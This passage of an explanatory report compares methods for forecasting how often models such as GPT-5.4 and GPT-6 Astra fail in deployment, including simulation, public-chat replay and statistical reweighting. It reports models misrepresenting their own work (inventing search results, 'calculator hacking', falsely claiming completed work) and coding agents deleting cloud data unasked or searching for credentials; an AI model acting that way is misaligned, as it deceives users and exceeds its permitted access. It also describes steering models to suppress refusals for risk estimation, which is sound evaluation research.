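| The forecast itself showed at least a 1.5-fold change | 10 of 12 | 13 of 17 |

Simulation was clearly better when production rates changed substantially. Neither method did much better than guessing on small changes, some of which are probably noise. For example, GPT-5.2's self-harm rate of 5.0 per 100,000 represents only about ten flagged replies in a sample of 200,000.

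The 12 out of 13 result is less useful to a developer than it looks, because before release a developer has only the forecast and can't know which rates will change substantially. When the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold, the direction was right 83% of the time, compared with 76% for Challenging Prompts. With so few predictions, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Extremism accounts for much of the difference between the methods. None of the four models failed on any extremism prompt in the curated set, Challenging Prompts, so that method predicted no change each time, and the study counted all three predictions as wrong. That is fair, since a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a change. With extremism excluded, simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts 7, and their totals over all changes were 17 and 16 out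 of 24. The simulation also had little evidence on extremism. If each simulation had about 200,000 replies, its forecasts correspond to between one and three flagged replies, and each correct prediction depended on a difference of one reply.

In one case, both methods predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

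The curated scores are unstable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.2 a failure rate of 7.3% on hate prompts, while the study gives 2.1%. For sexual content involving minors, the figures are 5.2% and 0.9%. GPT-5.4's scores are the same in both documents. With the card's figures, Challenging Prompts would have predicted a fall in both categories for GPT-5.4, but both production rates rose. Its correct predictions would drop from 7 out of 13 to 5. According to the card, scores for older models come from their latest versions, and results vary somewhat.

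### Curated and production rates by category

The study gives failure rates by category both on a curated set and in use, so the two can be compared directly. The curated rates below are shares of Challenging Prompts, and the production rates are flagged replies per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, curated | GPT-5.2, production | GPT-5.4, curated | GPT-5.4, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
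| Sexual content | 3.9% | 88.7 | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 19.0% | 56.0 | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% | 24.9 | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Hate | 2.1% | 17.8 | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% | 13.2 | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Violence | 9.1% | 11.4 | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 7.2 | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% | 5.0 | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.8 | 0.0% | 4.6 |

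"Violence" here means graphic depictions, while "violent wrongdoing" means helping with violent crime.

In production, GPT-5.2 was flagged for sexual content almost eight times as often as for violence, even though it failed more often on the curated violence prompts (9.1%) than on the curated sexual-content prompts (3.9%). Each percentage point of curated failures corresponded to about 23 production failures per 100,000 turns for sexual content but only 1.3 for violence, so no single conversion factor could turn the curated rates into production rates.

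Production rates also depend on how often people make each kind of request, so the curated rates could still be accurate about how GPT-5.2 handles difficult prompts. If GPT-5.2 failed on ordinary requests as often as on the curated ones, the production rates would imply that 2.3% of turns contained a request for disallowed sexual content and 0.13% a request for disallowed violence. The true shares are probably higher, because the curated prompts are harder than average. The data can't show how much of the reversal comes from the number of requests and how much from their difficulty.

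The zero failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing is a more serious problem. GPT-5.4 passed every curated prompt in that category, yet the judge flagged 11.4 replies per 100,000 in production, or roughly 80 in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. Some of these flags may be the judge's mistakes. But from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the curated failure rate fell from 7.7% to zero, which would suggest the problem had gone away, while the production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

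The curated rates still give some indication of how the categories rank in production. Over all nine categories, the rank correlation between curated and production rates was 0.39 for GPT-5.2 and 0.78 for GPT-5.4 (1 would mean identical order). Harassment was first or second on every list.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

To turn Challenging Prompts into a forecast of production rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

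$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

Here $x$ is a model's failure rate on the curated prompts and $q$ its production rate. They then put GPT-5.4's curated rate into the formula. Deployment simulation needs no such conversion, because the simulated rate is already a forecast. These are the forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Category | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Production |
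|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation forecast was closer to the production rate than the curated forecast in six of the nine categories. The curated forecast was 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and even further off for extremism. GPT-5.4 had failed on none of the curated prompts in those two categories.

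Three past models are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns, and the lines for sexual content and violent wrongdoing slope the wrong way. For sexual content, the past models that failed more often on the curated set had failed less often in production. GPT-5.4's curated failure rate rose, so the formula predicted that its production rate would fall to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2. A developer with results from 20 past models might get much better forecasts from the same prompts, so the poor forecast here doesn't show that every forecast from a curated set would be poor.

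The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. If the judge flags $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the score is

$$-\big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big)$$

and lower is better. They took the difference between two methods' scores in each category and tested the average difference by flipping the signs in every possible combination, 512 of them for nine categories. If an average at least as favourable to simulation appears in only a few of the combinations, luck is an unlikely explanation.

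The researchers had publicly registered their forecasts and tests, but the results changed as they revised both. The table gives the p-value for the claim that simulation was better.

| Version | Against Challenging Prompts | Against assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes not yet seen | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.047 | 0.66 |

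In April the researchers made the simulation more realistic and issued new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Those forecasts were blind, but OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. It also found it had entered one of GPT-5.2's production rates as 74 instead of 267.7. To the researchers' credit, they corrected these errors even though doing so made simulation look less good. But the final p-value of 0.047 was calculated after a correction made once the team had seen the outcomes, and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory.

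About 97% of simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts comes from three of the nine categories: sexual content, where the fitted line slopes the wrong way, and the two where Challenging Prompts produced no failures. The two methods performed similarly in the other six.

### The forecast that nothing will change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast also had a median error of about 1.5-fold.

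The study reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and production rates, but nearly any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change.

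Still, a forecast of no change cannot warn a developer that a rate will rise. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools, for instance by inventing search results, in 65 replies per 100,000. Simulation predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer could reasonably use simulation to detect large changes in advance, and check surprising forecasts before acting on them, since simulation has sometimes been badly wrong.

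### A 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI believes the behavior appeared with GPT-5.1. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change in the rate would have been 11.0, also too low but much closer.

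An error like this can have two causes. The replay may not reproduce the product faithfully, or people may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate them, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for model $X$'s failure rate on conversations from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for its rate in production. Then

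$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from an unfaithful replay, because the model and the conversations are the same on both sides. The second is the error from changed conversations. The two errors can partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfectly faithful replay, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the replay and production used different software to generate replies, a mismatch they have since fixed. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users ask. However, the 2.5-fold figure comes from two similar models released a few months apart. A much more lenient model, or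 one with new tools, could change people's conversations far more.

Calculator hacking also provides the main evidence that the audit for new failures works. The researchers found that auditing a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have surfaced the habit before release. Because the habit was fairly common, this is little evidence of how well the audit would find rarer failures. The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new failures. The researchers assumed that the audit catches every new failure that appears at least ten times in the sample. Under that assumption, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, new kinds of misaligned behaviour that occur at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or higher.

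Production rates also change while a single model is deployed. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions during a deployment, which may explain some of the weekly variation. A forecast can therefore miss the rate measured in one fortnight and still be a reasonable forecast for the next. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that using only the most recent ones would probably have worked better.

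### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the same 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production conversations. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

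That is a good result, given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. So an outsider could tell a failure that happens once in a thousand replies from one that happens once in a hundred thousand, but couldn't reliably detect a doubling.

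Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in production, though those conversations date from 2023 and could not have contained the behavior. The failure came from the model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

The forecasts were much less accurate for failures involving agents and tools. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and claiming to have completed work, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are agentic. A few extreme misses may explain the discrepancy. Larger errors for agentic failures are plausible in any case, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only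 a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and some judgments depend on it. Without it, a judge can hardly tell a model that states a guess as fact from one that is sincerely mistaken. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

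### Agreement with a synthetic test

Sheahan and Carroll also compared the WildChat replay with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented multi-turn conversations. Petri's scenarios test for serious misconduct, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight, so they are very different from WildChat's short chats.

The researchers sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. Because developers disagree about what content to allow, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the rankings by WildChat results and by Petri score had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

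This is the best evidence in these studies that an artificial test can rank models much as ordinary conversations do. Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misconduct.

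A third possibility is that both tests track general progress. Scores on both improved over time, and any two tests on which newer models do better will tend to rank models in a similar order. Ranking models from several developers and generations is also easier than predicting whether one kind of failure will rise in the next release, and predictions based on Challenging Prompts were often wrong about this. The study has production rates only for OpenAI's models, so for the others it shows that the two tests agree, not that either matches real use.

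Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with another judge, o3, and it hardly changed, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but a coding agent's session is harder to replay. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, run programs and contact other services, and the files have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

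Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5.4, write the results that each tool would have returned. They gave it four aids:

- the original conversation, so that the same command can get the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands that need no outside connection
- a database of past tool calls and their results
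- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in the real sessions.

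The realism result applies to one judge, whose instructions the researchers developed alongside the simulator's. A new model may notice oddities that this judge missed. The original conversation also helps less when the new model approaches the task differently from the old one, which is often when a developer most wants to know what it would do.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI published another set of forecasts when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate its harassment policy. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the curated harassment prompts in the same document, about 300 times the forecast rate. The forecast covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards block some replies. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes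 significant biases.

The same card includes a misleading curated score. GPT-5.5's failure rate on hate prompts was 13.2%, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Because of this labelling problem, someone forecasting from the curated score would have predicted a rise in hateful content.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 attempts by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra did, however, search for credentials more often than Sol. The simulation was less convincing than the earlier one, and a judge mistook the simulated session for the real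 one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI presents the result as evidence about use within the company, where employees give agents different tasks and access than outside customers do.

For chat, the Astra card again reports Challenging Prompts, but it has no section on representative ChatGPT conversations like the one in the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on Challenging Prompts. These cards show whether a new model handles a set of known difficult cases better than its predecessor, but finding out how often it fails in ordinary conversations would require a forecast like GPT-5.5's and a count after release.

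## Statistical corrections by reweighting and stratified sampling

A developer can also correct the failure rate from a curated test set without replaying anyone's conversations. It keeps the failure rate measured for each group of requests, but weights each group by its share of production traffic instead of its share of the test set. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and pollsters use it routinely. If retired people make up 40% of a poll's respondents but only 20% of voters, the pollster gives each retired respondent a weight of 0.5.

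### Reweighting the two models

Let $w_k$ be a group's share of traffic and $\hat f_k$ the failure rate measured on $n_k$ test prompts from that group. The corrected rate and its standard error are

$$\hat F = \sum_k w_k \hat f_k, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,\hat f_k(1-\hat f_k)}{n_k}}$$

Suppose that the test set for the two invented models has 500 direct and 500 disguised prompts. Model A fails on 5 of the direct ones and 250 of the disguised ones. About 99% of the harmful requests in the invented traffic are direct, so A's corrected failure rate among harmful requests is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or 1.5%. These are the results for both models, with 95% margins of error in percentage points:

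| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 25.5% ± 2.2 | 11.5% ± 1.9 |
| Reweighted | 1.5% ± 0.9 | 3.2% ± 1.5 |

Before weighting, B looks safer by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 3. After weighting, A looks safer by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of 1.7 if the two models' errors are independent. So although the unweighted result seemed decisive, the test can barely distinguish the models' safety in deployment.

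The reweighted margins are large compared with the rates because the disguised prompts now have almost no influence. A common summary is the effective sample size. If prompt $i$ has weight $v_i$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of this test set is about 510, so half of the 1,000 prompts add almost nothing to the precision of the overall estimate. A developer interested only in the 1.5% figure could use 950 direct prompts and 50 disguised ones, which would cut A's margin of error from 0.9 points to 0.6. But the margin for A's failure rate on disguised requests would grow from about 4 points to 14. The developer would need that rate if disguised requests became more common.

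B still becomes the safer model at about 67 disguised requests per million, and a share that small is hard to measure. A random sample of 100,000 requests would contain, on average, one disguised request if the share is 10 per million and about seven if it is 67. Perfect labels would usually be enough to distinguish those two cases. But a classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary request in 10,000 would produce about 100 false positives per million, enough to make B look safer whatever the true share is. It would also miss some disguised requests, because people write them to avoid detection.

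The tipping point could be anywhere from about 9 to 124 per million, counting only sampling error in the failure rates on direct prompts. The margins in the table leave out uncertainty about the shares, because the formula treats each $w_k$ as known exactly.

Sometimes nobody has measured what share of queries falls into a category, and researchers use the share of a broader category instead. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by a prevalence of 1%, a 0.2% chance of litigation, 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result, which they offer only as an illustration, is roughly $10,000 a year. But the 1% is the share of all queries that look like jailbreaks, whatever their subject. If one jailbreak in twenty sought copyrighted text, the estimate would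 fall to about $700.

They also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. That doesn't work for a benchmark full of hard cases, because its failure rate can be higher than the rate in deployment. Model A's failure rate on the benchmark is 25.5%, which is 17 times its rate among harmful requests in traffic.

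### Weighting single prompts

Sorting requests into a few groups is crude, and one can instead give every prompt its own weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$ for the test set and $q(x)$ its probability in traffic, the importance-weighted failure rate is

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\, y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model failed on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise. In the two-model example this is the same calculation as before. Each direct prompt has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and each disguised one a weight of 0.0198, so a failure on a direct prompt counts as much as 100 failures on disguised ones.

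Nobody can write down $p(x)$ or $q(x)$ for real text, so the usual approach is to estimate their ratio by training a classifier to tell test prompts from production requests. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from production, the estimated ratio for that prompt is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The method fails when the classifier separates test prompts from real requests too well. Prompts that could only have come from the test set get a weight of zero, and no test prompt represents the requests that only a user would send. A classifier could probably tell AdvBench's commands from ordinary requests easily, because they are full of incriminating phrases. If 990 of 1,000 test prompts had a weight of 0.01 and the other 10, which resembled real requests, had a weight of 99, the effective sample size would be about 10.

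### What weights can and can't repair

Reweighting test results gives the correct failure rate for deployment if every kind of real request appears in the test set, its share of traffic is known, and the model fails on it equally often in testing and deployment. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a way to find out which of these conditions has failed. In one of its examples, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland.

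Cai and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. First, Maryland may have more of the people who were already hard to classify in West Virginia. Second, people with the same recorded characteristics may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland. Third, Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in the West Virginia data. To separate the parts, they use a classifier like the one above to identify people who could plausibly have come from either state, and compare the states only on those people. Reweighting addresses the first part, but the other two generally require new data.

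The easiest distortion to correct in red-team results is a mix of topics that differs from what users ask about. If a test set has equal numbers of requests about legal advice and self-harm but users don't ask about them equally often, a developer can count both kinds of request in its logs and weight the success rate for each topic accordingly.

Differences in difficulty are harder to correct for. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) did so after rewriting benchmark questions in different writing styles. Some rewrites failed, which could have left too many easy questions in the new set. The researchers graded each question by the average score of all the models they tested, grouped questions of similar difficulty, and weighted the groups to match the original benchmark. This worked because they knew how many questions the original had at each level of difficulty. To grade users' requests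 the same way, a developer would have to run several models on a sample of them and judge the answers, and by then it could measure the failure rate directly. Easier substitutes, such as a classifier's score for how harmful a request looks, correct only for the part of difficulty they capture.

Topic labels capture little of the variation among prompts. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate clusters, such as planning an attack and role-playing a story.

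Even the wording of a single request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues used Grok 3 to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to disguise them. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A typical rewording would change the chance less, since this was the most extreme of 25. But any sensible scheme would put both versions in the same group, so a developer who tested only the original would get the wrong failure rate for that group, even with accurate weights.

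Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of request that the test set lacks. If such requests make up a share $m$ of harmful traffic, and $F$ is the failure rate on the rest, the overall rate can be anywhere from $(1-m)F$ to $(1-m)F + m$. For model A, with $F$ at 1.5% and $m$ at 5%, the range is 1.4% to 6.4%. The missing 5% adds more uncertainty than the test's sampling error does.

Weights also cannot help when a model behaves differently in the product than in the test. Many products run a model inside a scaffold, software that breaks a job into steps and combines the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports 60,112 scored answers from six models, which received benchmark questions either directly or through a scaffold. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits the input into pieces and merges the model's separate answers. It caused roughly one extra failure for every five questions on TruthfulQA,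 a test of common misconceptions, and one for every twelve on BBQ, a test of social bias. It improved results on XSTest and OR-Bench, which test for over-refusal. Another scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and it had only a small harmful effect. Because the questions were the same throughout, reweighting them could not turn the direct results into the scaffolded ones.

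An average can hide such a change if it affects only some users. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for subgroups whose results have become much worse, and then for the cause. The analyst must set a minimum subgroup size in advance, so the method could still miss a group as small as nurses asking about lethal doses.

### Oversampling hard cases with known probabilities

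Oversampling does not harm an estimate if the researcher records its extent. Epidemiologists do this in nested case-control studies, which draw cases and controls from a single group of patients whose size is known. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tried the design on data from 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg. Ultrasound found clots in 289 of them. All the patients also had a D-dimer blood test. It was abnormal in 892 patients, 271 of whom had a clot, so its positive predictive value was 30%.

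The researchers then pretended to have fewer data. They kept all 289 patients with clots and drew an equal number at random from the 1,006 without. In a typical sample, 178 of these controls had an abnormal D-dimer result. Used as it stands, such a sample gives a positive predictive value of 271/(271 + 178), or 60%, twice the true figure. But each control stands for 1,006/289, or 3.48, patients. With that weight the calculation becomes

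$$\frac{271}{271 + 3.48 \times 178} = 0.30$$

which is correct. Biesheuvel and colleagues drew 100 samples at each of four ratios of controls to cases, and the median was 0.30 every time.

In an ordinary case-control study the controls come from a population of unknown size, so nobody can calculate the 3.48. Red-team sets have the same defect: if a set contains ten phishing prompts, nobody knows how many users' phishing requests each one represents. Reweighting can fail even for a set taken from production. If conversations that went well had no chance of getting into OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, no weighting can account for them. An operator could avoid this with little extra work by keeping every flagged conversation plus a random one in 1,000 of the rest, and recording that fraction. The resulting set would be just as rich in failures, and it could also be used to estimate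 the production rate.

Biesheuvel and colleagues had an ultrasound result for every patient, so their design saves on the test being evaluated. Chatbot operators have the opposite problem. A judge model can score every reply cheaply, but people can check only a few of them. Doctors face this when they screen healthy people, because they seldom order a biopsy after a normal result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

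| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. That is far too high, because doctors biopsied most patients with abnormal scans and few of the others. The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that the unbiopsied patients in each row have the disease as often as the biopsied ones. This gives the last column and lowers the estimated sensitivity to 67/117, or 57%, while raising the estimated specificity from 58% to 91%.

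The assumption fails if doctors choose whom to biopsy for reasons that the scan result doesn't reflect, such as symptoms. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to cases where the decision depends on three screening tests. An operator would need a similar correction if its reviewers read conversations that a judge had flagged, a filter had stopped or a user had reported.

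Cronin and Vickers show that the correction is also unstable when few missed cases are found. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two diseased patients instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. They cite a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases. One missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered the figure to 70%. In a simulation where doctors verified a tenth of 5,000 patients, the corrected accuracy was about as precise as that of a fully verified study of 100 patients.

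Rare failures in traffic produce the same instability. In the invented traffic used earlier to illustrate judge error, the judge caught 180 of the 200 real failures in a million replies. Suppose people read all the flagged replies and 3,000 of the rest. About 94% of the time, they find none of the 20 missed failures and estimate 180 failures per million, which is slightly too low. The rest of the time, they find at least one. Each of the 3,000 replies represents about 333 unflagged replies, so finding one missed failure raises the estimate to 513 per million.

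Sampling by risk band helps, as in YouTube's sampling of views. Suppose an operator sorts the same million replies into three bands by a classifier's score, and people read 1,000 from each.

| Risk band | Replies | Failures | Each reply read stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 120 | 2 |
| Medium | 48,000 | 60 | 48 |
| Low | 950,000 | 20 | 950 |

This estimate is about as precise as one from 9,000 replies drawn at random, so the bands make each reviewer roughly three times as productive. The standard error is still about 150 per million when the true rate is 200 per million. Nearly all of that error comes from the low band, where one failure found by chance would add 950 per million to the estimate. To reduce the error much further, the operator needs a classifier that leaves fewer failures in the low band, or reviewers who can read far more of that band's replies.

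### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Some failures matter even at rates of one in a million or lower, and developers want to know about them before release. Researchers have tried to estimate these rates without first observing enough failures to calculate them directly.

Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers, the kind of network that underlies language models. They estimated how often a given network would rank a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next one, on inputs drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution. The true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, samples those more often, and weights each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is now the original distribution of inputs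 and $q$ the one that favours triggers. Activation extrapolation fits a curve to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare output. Importance sampling gave the better estimates.

The search for triggers is much like red-teaming, except that the weights record how unlikely each trigger was to come up. Those weights make the method hard to use on a chatbot. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method requires the exact probability of every input, which is available for tokens drawn from a formula but not for what users type. It adds that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no trigger, so the estimate falls to zero. This error is especially serious in a safety test because it understates the risk.

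*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* takes a different route, by extrapolating from a small set of queries to a large one. Jones, Tong and colleagues first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the bad behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest one tends to rise predictably as the set grows. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that

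$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)$$

and fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest values in the small set.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Written as a power of ten, the success rate has gone from an exponent of −6 to −4, and the formula implies that each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had seen no failures among 1,000 queries would therefore have a warning that failures may appear with more queries.

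To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of query counts and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

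Most of these results concern the chance that a model would write one fixed sentence of instructions. This chance takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled real answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5.

All the queries for a substance came from the same model with the same instructions, so the experiment changed the number of queries but not their mix. Jones and colleagues state that they assume the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that a developer could approximate this by drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. The method would then extrapolate from a representative sample of traffic to a larger number of queries, but it can't make a curated set representative.

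Angell and colleagues deal with the expensive step in this method, which is estimating a tiny elicitation probability for each query. They apply importance sampling to the model's outputs instead of its inputs. First they make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to its internal values to make refusals less likely. They sample answers $x$ to a query $c$ from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's risk as

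$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful. Suppose that the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version half the time. In 500 tries, the original has a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer. The unsafe version produces about 250, with an average weight of 1/5,000, and these give the right estimate. Unlike the probability of a user's request, the probability of an answer is something a developer can compute, because the model assigns one to every token.

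On 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and five open models, estimates from 1,000 samples of the unsafe version generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples of the original. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, the method needed about a twentieth of the usual samples. Angell and colleagues left out requests where 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful response, because they had nothing to compare the estimates with. The accuracy of the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4, is therefore unknown.

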